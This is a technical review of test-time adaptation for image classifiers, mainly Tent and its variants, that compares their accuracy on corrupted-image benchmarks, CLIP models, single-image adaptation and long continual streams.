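The entropy steps account for 1.12 points of Tent's 13.29-point gain, or 8%. The earlier experiment by Rusak and colleagues, on a WideResNet-28 from the same public collection, found errors of 26.5%, 14.4% and 13.3%, all within 0.1 points of the averages here.

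All three methods improved significantly on the source model, but their intervals overlap so much that Guha Majumdar and Saha advise against ranking them. However, the overlap is weak evidence that the methods perform equally well. The intervals are wide because the change in accuracy varies so much across conditions, from small losses on slightly brightened images to a gain of almost 40 points on the most severe impulse noise, and it varies in much the same way for every method. Comparing Tent directly with test-time normalization, condition by condition, would remove this shared variation. The study tests each method only against the source model, but Tent has the higher average accuracy at every severity.

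| Severity | Source model | Test-time normalization | Tent | Added by entropy steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 81.34% | 88.33% | 89.12% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 67.64% | 83.38% | 84.79% | 1.41 |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% | 1.86 |

Tent's recomputed statistics and entropy steps both help more as the corruption gets more severe. Both also help most on noise, where the new statistics gained 25.9 points and the entropy steps added another 2.0. On weather corruptions, the gains were 4.6 and 0.6 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha note that the source model is already fairly accurate on weather corruptions, which leaves less to gain.

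How much the entropy steps help also depends on how the operator runs them. At severity 5, Tent's error here is 18.6%, compared with 20.4% for test-time normalization. But under the continual protocol in the survey by Maharana and colleagues, the entropy steps made the result slightly worse.

#### Conditions in which adaptation did harm

Tent was less accurate than the source model on brightness at severities 1 to 3 and on fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Test-time normalization and EATA were less accurate than the source model on the same six conditions and on fog at severity 2. The source model was right on at least 90% of the images in these conditions, so there were few errors to correct.

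Recomputed statistics caused most of Tent's loss on brightness at severity 1 in Guha Majumdar and Saha's results. Test-time normalization lost 0.79 points and Tent lost 1.14, so the entropy steps account for only 0.35 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha nevertheless regard new statistics as the safer change and suggest that entropy minimization can overshoot when predictions are already good. A likely reason for the larger loss from new statistics is that 200 images give a noisier estimate than the stored statistics, which still suit images that have barely changed. An operator who expects mostly clean inputs should therefore measure the accuracy of test-time normalization on clean images before considering Tent.

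#### The near-inactivity of EATA

EATA also takes entropy steps, but its accuracy differed from that of test-time normalization by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha conclude that its filtering can leave too few images for effective adaptation. Their similarity threshold probably explains most of this. Their version skips an image if its class probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with a running average of earlier predictions. When the ten CIFAR classes are equally common, that average approaches 0.1 for every class. Its cosine similarity with any possible prediction is then at least 0.32, so the filter would skip nearly every image. With 1,000 equally common classes, the minimum is 0.03, and a threshold of 0.05 would let some confident predictions through. The result therefore doesn't show how well EATA works on CIFAR-10-C with a suitable threshold.

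#### Batch size and a longer stream

On six of the corruptions, at severities 3 and 5, Guha Majumdar and Saha also varied the batch size. The accuracy of test-time normalization rose from 82.27% with batches of 32 images to 83.35% with 128 and 83.62% with 512. Tent reached 83.82%, 85.06% and 84.77% at the same sizes, so the entropy steps added the least at the largest batch size. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates. A stream of 10,000 images allows 313 steps with batches of 32 and 20 with batches of 512. Because both changed together, the experiment can't establish that the smaller number of steps caused the drop at 512.

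In another test, the six corruptions followed one another for 256 batches without a reset, and Gaussian noise appeared twice. Test-time normalization carries nothing over between batches and scored 72.46% on Gaussian noise both times. Tent rose from 74.37% to 76.37%, so the scales and shifts it learned in between seem to have helped. None of the methods collapsed, but 256 batches is a short stream for a deployed system.

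### A network that gained nothing from new statistics

ResNeXt101 is a convolutional network with batch normalization and about 88 million parameters. One version was trained only on ImageNet, and the other was trained first on 3.5 billion weakly labeled Instagram images and then on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues adapted both to ImageNet-C and obtained the following mCE values.

| Training data | Source model | New statistics | New statistics and entropy steps |
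|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.6% | 56.8% | 44.3% |
| Instagram, then ImageNet | 51.7% | 51.8% | 40.8% |

For the first version, recomputing the statistics lowered mCE by 9.8 points, and the entropy steps lowered it by another 12.5. For the second, the entropy steps produced the whole gain of about 11 points. Relative to the mCE with recomputed statistics, the entropy steps reduced error by 22% for one version and 21% for the other, so they worked about equally well whether or not the new statistics had helped.

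Schneider and colleagues had already found that recomputing the statistics did not help this version, and that it raised the mCE of a larger network with the same pretraining from 45.7% to 47.3%. They suggested that training on very large datasets might make this kind of adaptation unnecessary. Given the entropy result, their suggestion can apply only to recomputing the statistics, because entropy minimization could still correct some of the pretrained network's many errors on corrupted images.

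Rusak and colleagues departed somewhat from Tent as published by tuning the settings on the held-out corruptions and making four passes over the data. Most of the gain came in the first pass, however, which lowered the mCE on the held-out corruptions from 47.4% to 40.9%. Three more passes brought it to 39.1%. The entropy steps are therefore worth testing even on a network that gains nothing from test-time normalization, though other strong models, including transformers, may respond differently.

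### Group normalization as a control

Group normalization has no stored statistics to replace, so it can serve as a control for the entropy steps. Rusak and colleagues compared it with batch normalization in a small network on CIFAR-10-C, and also measured the effect of new statistics alone.

| Normalization | Source model | New statistics | With entropy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 25.8% | 18.7% | 13.1% |
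| Group | 18.6% | – | 18.0% |

Another table in the same paper gives 18.4% for the last value because it swaps the results of entropy minimization and robust pseudo-labeling. The results for individual corruptions support 18.0%.

Recomputing the statistics brings the version with batch normalization to 18.7%, almost the same as the 18.6% of the unadapted version with group normalization. The entropy steps then improve the batch normalization version by 5.6 points and the group normalization version by only 0.6. If recomputed statistics were the only advantage of batch normalization, the two versions should have gained about equally from these steps. The steps themselves therefore seem to work better in a network that normalizes over the batch.

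The experiment doesn't show why. With group normalization, the entropy steps lowered the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions but raised it on Gaussian noise, from 39.1% to 41.6%, and on impulse noise, from 30.2% to 32.8%. In the August 2026 study, recomputed statistics help most on noise, so test-time normalization may give the entropy steps better predictions to start from on these corruptions. The gradient also differs, because with batch normalization it passes through statistics that the images in a batch share.

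Larger networks show a similar pattern. Schneider and colleagues report an mCE of 72.4% for a ResNet-50 with group normalization. The usual version, with batch normalization, has a higher mCE of 76.7%, but recomputing its statistics lowers this to 62.2%. When Rusak and colleagues applied entropy minimization to BigTransfer, a pretrained ResNet-50 with group normalization, its mCE rose from 55.0% to 56.4%. Adaptation can reverse the ranking of two such networks, so anyone choosing between them should compare them after adaptation.

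### What the two changes do to the features

Both changes lower the error, but they may do so in different ways. Wang and colleagues plotted the features inside a network on CIFAR-100 images with Gaussian noise. They compared the source model, test-time normalization, Tent and an oracle optimized on the true labels of the test images. For reference, they also plotted the source model's features on clean images.

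The noise moved the features away from the clean ones, and recomputing the statistics moved them partway back. Compared with test-time normalization, Tent produced features that were less like the clean ones but more like the oracle's. Wang and colleagues infer that the entropy steps affect the features differently from normalization, in a way specific to the classification task.

Some of the movement away from the clean features results from how the layer computes its output. After the layer standardizes a channel with batch statistics, the output has mean β and standard deviation γ. With the source model's γ and β, the channel has the same mean and standard deviation as it does on clean images. Changing γ or β therefore moves at least one of the two away from its clean value, whether or not the change improves the predictions.

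The movement toward the oracle is more informative, because entropy minimization uses no labels and could have moved the features in another direction. The evidence is limited to plots for one type of corruption, with no measured distance. The movement is consistent with the results for the ResNeXt101 pretrained on Instagram images, where entropy minimization lowered the error but recomputing the statistics did not.

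## Whether adaptation still helps strong and robust models

A stronger source model makes fewer errors, so adaptation has fewer to correct. Entropy minimization still lowered the error on corrupted photographs by a fifth or more for most of the strong convolutional networks that Rusak and colleagues tested. Results for newer networks are more mixed. Tent raises the average accuracy of some vision transformers but lowers their accuracy on some individual corruptions, and it makes CLIP less accurate on corrupted images.

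### Strong convolutional networks

Rusak and colleagues adapted networks that differed in size and training to ImageNet-C, again with settings tuned on the held-out corruptions. They adapted EfficientNet-L2, the largest, for only one pass over the data because more passes would have taken too much computation.

Two of the networks were trained with methods meant to make them robust. One was trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through an image-processing network with altered weights. The other, EfficientNet-L2, was trained with Noisy Student, in which one network labels extra images (300 million here) and another learns from those labels while noise is added to its training. The table gives the mCE before and after entropy minimization.

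| Network | Training | Before | After | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.7% | 51.6% | 25.1 | 33% |
| ResNeXt101 | ImageNet | 66.6% | 44.3% | 22.3 | 33% |
| DenseNet161 | ImageNet | 66.4% | 47.7% | 18.7 | 28% |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6% | 42.6% | 11.0 | 21% |
| ResNeXt101 | DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5% | 35.5% | 9.0 | 20% |
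| EfficientNet-L2 | Noisy Student | 28.3% | 23.0% | 5.3 | 19% |

The gain in points is almost five times as large for the plain ResNet-50 as for EfficientNet-L2, but the relative reduction is less than twice as large. Much of the remaining difference comes from recomputing the normalization statistics. After that step, the entropy steps remove 17% of the remaining mCE for the plain ResNet-50 and 22% for the plain ResNeXt101. EfficientNet-L2 kept its stored statistics, so its whole gain comes from the entropy steps. On these three networks, the entropy steps removed a roughly similar share of the error whether the source model was weak or strong.

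Robust training and adaptation can partly replace each other. The plain ResNeXt101 gets 44.3% with adaptation, and the robust version gets 44.5% without it. Using both gives 35.5%, so adaptation is still worth trying on a robustly trained network.

The gains were smaller on images without artificial corruption. On ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions, entropy minimization lowered the error of the plain ResNet-50 from 63.8% to 56.1% and that of EfficientNet-L2 from 23.5% to 19.7%. The stronger network's error fell by fewer percentage points but by a larger proportion, 16% compared with 12%. On the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, the error of EfficientNet-L2 fell only from 16.5% to 15.5%. Robust pseudo-labeling lowered this network's error further, to 17.4% on ImageNet-R and 14.8% on ImageNet-A.

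Test-time adaptation can help less when training has already used the target data. Rusak and colleagues tested three versions of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10-C. Entropy minimization lowered the error of the ordinary version from 24.2% to 11.2%. It lowered the error of a version trained by self-supervised domain adaptation from 27.7% to 16.7%, and that of a version trained by adversarial domain adaptation only from 29.7% to 28.5%. Rusak and colleagues suggest that the weights of a domain-adapted network are already a compromise between the source and target data, which new scales and shifts can't easily improve. Poor tuning may also be a reason, and they suspected it in the self-supervised version.

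### Strong networks that became worse

On ImageNet-D, entropy minimization left EfficientNet-L2 with almost no accuracy on infographics. The failure doesn't seem specific to entropy. Rusak and colleagues' main ImageNet-D results show an even larger rise in error, from 77.9% to 94.3%. These results differ throughout from the entropy minimization results, so they probably come from robust pseudo-labeling.

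Robust training didn't cause such a failure in ResNet-50. In the same main results, the version trained with DeepAugment and AugMix improved on every style except quick drawings, as the plain version did. Its error on sketches started lower than the plain version's and fell further, from 75.2% to 61.3%, a drop of 13.9 points compared with 9.0.

The other exception is BigTransfer, the pretrained ResNet-50 with group normalization. Entropy minimization raised its mCE by 1.4 points, while robust pseudo-labeling lowered it by 0.6. BigTransfer has no released version with batch normalization, so it is unclear from this result whether the normalization or the pretraining was responsible.

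Later work makes group normalization a plausible cause. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended SAR and examined how Tent behaves with different normalization layers. With a group-normalized ResNet-50, Tent worked on Gaussian noise at severity 3 but ended up giving nearly every image the same label at severity 5. Its average accuracy across the corruptions at severity 5 was lower than the source model's. Success on moderate shifts therefore doesn't guarantee success on severe ones, so it is worth testing such a network on severe shifts too.

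### Vision transformers and ConvNeXt

Most vision transformers use layer normalization, so any gain from Tent must come from entropy minimization. Niu and colleagues found that Tent's accuracy on ViT-Base was stable at batch sizes from 1 to 64, whereas its accuracy on a ResNet-50 with batch normalization fell sharply at batch sizes below 8. The transformer also did about as well on a mixture of corruptions as on each one separately.

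Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy*, reported Tent results for two strong networks, ViT-Base and ConvNeXt-Tiny. The ViT-Base has 85.1% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a convolutional network that borrows several design choices from transformers, including layer normalization. They used batches of 64 images from ImageNet-C at the highest severity, chose the best learning rate for each method, and restored the source parameters before each corruption.

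| Network | Source model | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 55.0% | 63.0% | 66.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 43.2% | 46.3% | 54.2% |

These figures are accuracies. Tent removed 18% of the transformer's errors, about the same share as for EfficientNet-L2, but only 5% of ConvNeXt's. When Li and colleagues didn't reset the networks between corruptions, Tent's accuracy was 60.8% on the transformer and 40.6% on ConvNeXt, which is lower than ConvNeXt's accuracy without adaptation.

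Tent's effect varied widely between corruptions. On the transformer, it raised accuracy on 13 of the 15, with the largest gain on contrast, from 36.6% to 66.1%. It lowered accuracy on snow from 60.2% to 54.6% and on frost from 62.4% to 59.7%. On ConvNeXt, it raised accuracy on 11 corruptions by an average of 8.9 points, but accuracy fell from 25.2% to 1.8% on elastic transformation, from 15.9% to 5.4% on glass blur and from 53.2% to 36.1% on frost. A system that encounters one of these corruptions could lose most of its accuracy even though Tent raises the benchmark average.

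How much Tent helps depends on the weights as well as the architecture. The ViT-Base that Jung and colleagues adapted started at 31.6% on the same benchmark and reached 51.2% with Tent. Li and colleagues' version started at 55.0%, already higher than that, and gained 8 points instead of 20. The learning rate can also reverse the result, as it did for the transformer in the survey by Wang, Luo and colleagues. Claims about whether Tent works on vision transformers are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the weights and the learning rate.

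#### Limiting the influence of single images

Li and colleagues trace part of the harm to images with unusually large gradients. Their remedy, per-sample clipping, computes a separate gradient g for each image and replaces it with

g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and C a chosen limit. A gradient longer than C keeps its direction but shrinks to length C, and only then does the method average over the batch. If 63 images have gradients of length 1 and one has a gradient of length 100, that one image can outweigh all the others together. With C = 1, it counts as much as any other image.

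Clipping raised Tent's accuracy on the transformer from 63.0% to 68.0% when the model was reset between corruptions. Accuracy rose to 71.0% on snow and 68.8% on frost, both well above the source model's. Clipping the average gradient of the whole batch gave 61.2% at best, because the large gradient has already determined the direction of the average.

On ImageNet-R, Tent lowered the transformer's accuracy from 59.2% to 54.2%, while Tent with gradient clipping raised it to 68.6%. Plain Tent's poor result therefore doesn't mean that the network couldn't benefit from lower entropy. On ConvNeXt, however, clipping raised average accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.1% and left accuracy on elastic transformation at 1.6%, so large gradients can't explain every failure.

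Niu and colleagues rejected clipping for SAR, arguing that gradient lengths vary too much between models and shifts for any general limit to work. The transformer experiments partly support this. At C = 1, the limit shortened almost every gradient, so the images had nearly equal influence and the exact limit hardly mattered. At C = 10, it affected 16% of the images, and accuracy fell to 20.0% on snow and 11.4% on frost. A low limit seems safer than one meant to catch only the longest gradients, but the learning rate then has to suit the shorter gradients.

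### CLIP and other image-text models

CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions instead of images with class labels. One encoder turns an image into a vector, and another does the same for a text describing each class, such as "a photo of a bus". A softmax over the similarities between the image vector and the text vectors gives the class probabilities, so Tent can minimize their entropy without changing the model's architecture.

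Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPTTA*, tested this on a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. They updated the image encoder's scales and shifts ten times on each batch of 128 images, without resetting the model between batches. Their own method, CLIPTTA, uses a different loss. The table gives accuracies.

| Data | CLIP | Tent | SAR | CLIPTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 60.2% | 56.4% | 67.8% | 80.7% |
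| CIFAR-100-C | 35.2% | 31.4% | 43.2% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet-C | 25.5% | 17.6% | 33.6% | 41.1% |
| VisDA-C | 87.1% | 89.3% | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| PACS | 96.1% | 96.6% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| OfficeHome | 82.5% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet variants | 59.4% | 60.2% | 60.6% | 63.4% |

Tent lowered CLIP's accuracy on all three corruption benchmarks and raised it slightly on the four sets with other shifts. Lafon and colleagues attribute the failures to low starting accuracy. That explanation fits most of the results, but CLIP started at about 60% on both CIFAR-10-C and the ImageNet variants, and Tent lowered its accuracy only on CIFAR-10-C. On clean images, Tent raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.1% to 72.9% but left ImageNet almost unchanged, at 66.5% compared with 66.7%.

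#### The argument that entropy is the wrong loss

Lafon and colleagues argue that adaptation should resemble the model's original training. An ordinary classifier is trained to raise the probability of the correct class, and entropy minimization is similar but uses the model's own predictions in place of labels. CLIP is instead trained to match the images in a batch to their captions, so its loss for one image depends on the other pairs in the batch, whereas Tent's loss is computed for each image separately. As support, Lafon and colleagues cite earlier work on fine-tuning with labels, in which CLIP did better when researchers kept its original training loss.

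Their replacement first gives each image in the batch the caption of its predicted class. It then calculates a softmax for each image over the captions in the batch instead of over all classes, and minimizes the entropy of the result. If the model predicts "car" for 96 images and "bus" for 32, the softmax contains 96 copies of the car caption and 32 of the bus caption. The full loss also matches captions to images, but the main experiments omit this part.

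With two classes, the difference from Tent is easy to calculate. Let q(a) and q(b) be an image's usual class probabilities, and N(a) and N(b) the numbers of images predicted as each class. The share of the new softmax that goes to class a is

r(a) = N(a) q(a) / [N(a) q(a) + N(b) q(b)],

and r(b) is the rest. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient for the leading logit has the size

- q(a) q(b) ln[q(a) / q(b)] for Tent
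- r(a) r(b) ln[q(a) / q(b)] for the loss over captions.

Suppose an image has a probability of 0.6 for car and 0.4 for bus, in a batch of 128.

| Predicted as car | Predicted as bus | Gradient with Tent | Gradient with the caption loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| 96 | 32 | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| 127 | 1 | 0.097 | 0.002 |
| 128 | 0 | 0.097 | 0 |

Tent pushes the image toward car equally hard in every row. The caption loss pushes less as more of the batch is predicted to be car, and stops when all of it is. Lafon and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, the push stops once all predictions fall in one class. Their measurements on CIFAR-10-C are consistent with this. Tent's predictions concentrated on fewer and fewer classes, and over 30% of the initially correct ones became wrong, compared with fewer than 7% for CLIPTTA.

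They also argue that the other images in a batch can correct a wrong prediction. In the two-class case, the image's own gradient can't do this, because it always favors the leading class. With three or more classes, many copies of a competing caption can pull the image toward that caption's class, which helps if that class is correct and does harm otherwise.

#### The case for keeping entropy

The caption loss is itself an entropy, and with two equally common classes it has the same gradient as Tent's loss. This weakens the claim that entropy itself doesn't suit CLIP. The improvement may come from making the loss depend on the whole batch, whether or not that resembles CLIP's training. Adding a batch-level diversity term to Tent would test this directly. The main ablation in *CLIPTTA* adds such a term only to the new loss, where it raises average accuracy from 58.5% to 58.8%. Tent reaches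 47.1%, so the new loss alone accounts for nearly all of the gain.

SAR provides the best evidence that entropy minimization can improve a contrastively trained model if the method filters the images and controls the updates. SAR minimizes the usual entropy over classes, and it raised CLIP's accuracy by about 8 points on each corruption benchmark. But it remained 7 to 13 points behind CLIPTTA on the same data, so the choice of loss probably matters too.

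Poor tuning may also explain some of Tent's bad results. Rusak and colleagues object that another group ran Tent with its default settings on new data, and they expect that a tuned version would have done better. The same objection applies to any benchmark that gives every method the settings that suit the new method. Better settings might reduce Tent's losses on CLIP, but an operator would have to find them without labels.

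Rusak and colleagues found that a vision transformer improved when they adapted it with DINO, the loss that had trained its features. This offers some support for matching the adaptation loss to the training loss, but they didn't try entropy minimization on that network, so we can't tell which loss would have worked better.

Some methods for CLIP leave the image encoder unchanged. TPT also minimizes entropy, but it adjusts the text prompts, using many altered copies of each image. In Lafon and colleagues' tests, it reached 62.4% on the ImageNet variants, better than Tent, but averaged 38.7% on the three corruption benchmarks, below the 40.3% of unadapted CLIP. TDA uses no gradients and corrects predictions with a store of earlier ones. It averaged 42.5% on the corruption benchmarks. Both methods were far below CLIPTTA's 58.1% on corruptions, but TDA had the best result of all on the ImageNet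 variants, 65.0%, after tuning for each dataset.

#### Images of unknown classes

People often use CLIP on collections whose contents they don't know in advance, so some images may belong to none of the listed classes. Lafon and colleagues simulated this by adding 128 pictures of places to each batch of 128 clean ImageNet images. The ImageNet images needed no adaptation, but Tent lowered accuracy on them from 66.7% to 12.4%, solely because of the added pictures. The model has to give each picture of a place some ImageNet label, and lowering the entropy of that prediction makes it more confident in the label. With SAR, accuracy on the ImageNet images fell to 58.8%, while with CLIPTTA it rose slightly to 67.6%.

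### Costs for a model that already works

Users of a strong model may depend on its probabilities as well as its labels, for example to decide which cases a person should check. Entropy minimization makes predictions more confident whether or not they become more accurate. Rusak and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For a plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, adaptation raised this error from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points, and from 2.9 to 18.7 at the highest severity. Their table lists identical values for entropy minimization and robust pseudo-labeling, so one row may be a copying error, but they report that both losses make calibration worse. Any confidence threshold chosen for the source model needs rechecking after adaptation.

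A strong model has little to gain on clean images. In Li and colleagues' test, Tent lowered the ViT-Base's accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet validation set from 85.1% to 84.7%. This small loss is acceptable if corrupted images are common, but an operator who sees few of them may lose accuracy overall.

Adaptation also creates a privacy risk. The updated parameters depend on every image the model has processed, so someone who can inspect or query the model might learn something about those images. Li and colleagues limit this risk with differential privacy, which bounds how much replacing one image can change the distribution of possible results. Their version of Tent clips each image's gradient and adds random noise to the sum. Smaller values of the parameter ε give a stricter guarantee.

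| Version of Tent on ViT-Base, no resets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source model | 55.0% |
| Private, ε = 1 | 58.5% |
| Private, ε = 20 | 62.9% |
| Ordinary Tent | 60.8% |
| Clipping without noise | 64.9% |

Even the strictest version was more accurate than the source model. The looser version beat ordinary Tent because clipping improved accuracy more than the noise reduced it. The guarantee requires that each image affect only its own gradient, which rules out batch normalization, so anyone who needs this protection would have to choose a network with layer or group normalization.

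### Adversarially trained models and attacks

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that the model misclassifies it. Adversarial training generates these attacks during training and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly. Such a network may still do badly in fog, which changes an image differently and much more. The robust networks in Rusak and colleagues' main results were trained on varied distortions instead of attacks, so their gains are only indirect evidence that Tent would help an adversarially trained network on natural corruptions. An adversarially trained network's stored normalization statistics come partly from attacked images, so an operator should first compare its accuracy on corrupted images using stored and recomputed statistics.

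It is harder to establish whether entropy minimization can also defend against attacks. A successful attack often produces a confident wrong prediction. An entropy step on that image alone is then small and favors the wrong class, so it is unlikely to restore the correct label. Adaptation can still interfere with an attack by moving the decision boundary, because the attacker calculated the change to the image for the model before the update.

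Wang, Ju and colleagues, including several of Tent's developers, built a defense on this idea in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021). Their method, dent ("defensive entropy minimization"), adapts the model during testing so that the attacker has no fixed target. They reported that it made both ordinary and adversarially trained networks more robust, including against attacks designed with the defense in mind.

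Croce, Gowal and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion about such defenses in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). They tested a range of methods that change the model or its input during testing, using attacks suited to each. None significantly improved on the underlying fixed model, some weakened it, and all required more computation per prediction.

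The two results can differ so much because it's difficult to attack an adaptive model properly. An attack computed on the source model doesn't account for the update, and one designed to account for it may rely on misleading gradients. If either attack fails, the defense looks strong, even though an attacker who runs the adaptation step while searching for a perturbation might still succeed. Accuracy under a standard attack is therefore weak evidence for an adaptive defense. An operator who expects deliberate attacks should rely on adversarial training and treat any protection from Tent as unproven.

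## Keeping or resetting the updates: online, offline and episodic use

After each update, an operator can keep the new scales and shifts for later inputs or reset them to the source model's values. Online, offline and episodic use differ in which updates they keep.

| Regime | When the model predicts an input | Updates that affect the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Online | as the input arrives, normally before learning from it | those from all earlier batches |
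| Offline | after updating on the whole test set | those from all batches, including later ones |
| Episodic | during or after an update on the current image, batch or domain | only those from the current episode |

A reset restores the scales, the shifts and the optimizer's momentum. It does not affect the normalization statistics, because Tent recomputes them for every batch.

The term "episodic" is clear only when the length of the episode is given, because papers use different lengths. Wang and colleagues use it for adapting to a single image in a segmentation test. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, use it for a version of Tent that resets after each batch of 64 images. Li and colleagues treat a whole corruption as one episode. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, describe a method that restarts from the source model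 for every input, and call it "offline". Maharana and colleagues use "continual" for adaptation with no reset and no knowledge of when the domain changes.

These differences can determine whether "episodic" Tent does better or worse than online Tent. In Li and colleagues' experiments with ViT-Base, resetting before each corruption raised Tent's accuracy from 60.8% to 63.0%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-50, resetting after each batch raised its mean corruption error (mCE) from 54.4% to 64.7%.

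Resetting the model after every batch leaves little reason to take gradient steps. Tent normally predicts a batch before updating on it, so the reset would discard the update before it was used, and the predictions would be the same as those of test-time normalization. Zhang and colleagues instead had the model predict after its update. They compared this with recomputing the normalization statistics on three versions of ResNet-50, and the table gives the mCE on ImageNet-C.

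| Training of ResNet-50 | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent, reset after each batch | Tent, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7% | 61.6% | 64.7% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6% | 45.4% | 47.1% | 43.5% |
| Moment exchange and CutMix | 74.8% | 60.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

The version without gradient steps had some advantage, since it used batches of 256 images and gave the stored statistics equal weight with the batch statistics. Still, one step at Tent's small learning rate barely changes the parameters, and it requires a backward pass and a second forward pass.

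### The cost of predicting before learning

Online use is less accurate than offline use because the model predicts the early batches before it has learned much. Wang and colleagues measured the difference by running Tent both ways.

| Data | Passes over the data | Online error | Offline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 1 | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| House numbers to MNIST | 1 | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| House numbers to MNIST | 10 | 8.4% | 8.2% |

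The fairest baseline for measuring how much online use loses relative to offline use is test-time normalization, which learns nothing from earlier batches. Its error is 49.9% on ImageNet-C and 15.7% on MNIST. On ImageNet-C, Tent lowers this error by 7.6 points offline and 5.9 online, so online use loses about a fifth of the benefit of the entropy steps. On MNIST, it loses 2.5 of the 5.7 points gained offline, or 44%. Stream length probably explains much of this difference, since MNIST allows only 79 updates, compared with 782 for a single ImageNet-C corruption.

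After ten passes the gap nearly closes, because the model has already seen every image several times before the last pass. But an operator can't get the 8.4% on a live stream, because each image arrives once and needs an immediate prediction. Offline use suits work such as sorting an archive, where all the images are available and nobody needs the predictions immediately.

### Adapting to a single image

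An operator who handles unrelated images may want to adapt to each one and then reset. Wang and colleagues state that Tent can't do this in classification. An entropy step pushes a single prediction further toward the class that already leads, so the label could change only as a side effect of how the parameters act on the logits. The reset then discards the update before another image can benefit. (Segmentation is different because one image contains many pixels to classify.)

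Adapting to a single image is difficult when the parameters are reset after each one. Without resets, a network that doesn't normalize over the batch can learn from images one at a time, as ViT-Base did with Tent.

MEMO gets round the obstacle by making its own batch. For each image it

1. creates altered copies with AugMix
2. averages the class probabilities over the copies
3. takes one gradient step on all the model's parameters to lower the entropy of that average
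4. predicts the original image and restores the source parameters.

Suppose the vehicle's classifier gives an image a probability of 0.55 for car and 0.45 for bus, and gives three altered copies 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 for car. Plain entropy minimization would push the first copy toward car and the other two toward bus. The average over the copies is 0.30 for car and 0.70 for bus, so minimizing the entropy of that average pushes all three toward bus. The classifier uses the same parameters for the original image, so its predicted label may change. This helps if most of the copies are classified correctly and hurts if they are not.

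Using several copies of the image matters more than averaging their predictions before computing the entropy. When Zhang and colleagues instead minimized the mean of the copies' separate entropies, a small residual network had an error of 20.0% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 19.6% for MEMO and 22.5% without adaptation. For a robustly trained vision transformer on ImageNet-C, the mCE was 41.2%, compared with 40.6% for MEMO and 49.4% without adaptation.

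On ImageNet-C, MEMO, which adapts to a single image, helped a ResNet-50 much less than online Tent did. MEMO lowered the mCE from 76.7% to 69.9%, while online Tent lowered it to 54.4%. Mixing the single image's normalization statistics into the stored ones was alone enough to reach 71.4%. On the transformer, MEMO did better than online Tent, with an mCE of 40.6% against 46.8%. MEMO also lowered the transformer's error on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A from 73.9% to 69.8%, while Tent raised it to 82.1%. The images in ImageNet-A share no corruption, so adapting to one does little to help with the next.

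MEMO is slow. With 64 copies, it took 0.97 seconds per image on ResNet-50, mostly to create the copies, compared with 0.025 seconds for the mixed statistics alone. Using four copies cut this to 0.10 seconds and kept a good part of the gain. The resets are also necessary, because when Zhang and colleagues carried MEMO's updates forward, the model tended to end up giving every image the same label with full confidence. They suggest that updating only the batch-normalization parameters might prevent this.

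### A long stream and a fixed reset interval

Most tests of online adaptation are much shorter than a real deployment. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a much longer test, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in *RDumb*. Each run contains 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64.

CCC applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to each image. To move from motion blur to Gaussian noise, for example, it lowers the severity of the blur or raises that of the noise in steps of 0.25, until only noise remains. It then moves from noise to a third corruption in the same way. It chooses steps that keep the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 close to 34% in the easy streams, 17% in the medium streams and 2% in the hard streams. To find these paths, Press and colleagues measured the network's accuracy on 463 million corrupted images. Each difficulty level has nine runs, which combine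 three orders of corruptions with three speeds of change.

RDumb returns the model to its source parameters after every 1,000 updates. Between resets, it adapts with ETA, which is EATA without the penalty on drift from the source parameters. The table gives the mean accuracy of ResNet-50 over the whole stream.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
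| Test-time normalization | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent fell far below the source model at every difficulty, but test-time normalization didn't, because it carries nothing from one batch to the next. An operator who can't monitor a system may therefore prefer test-time normalization, even though it scores 3 to 11 points lower than RDumb.

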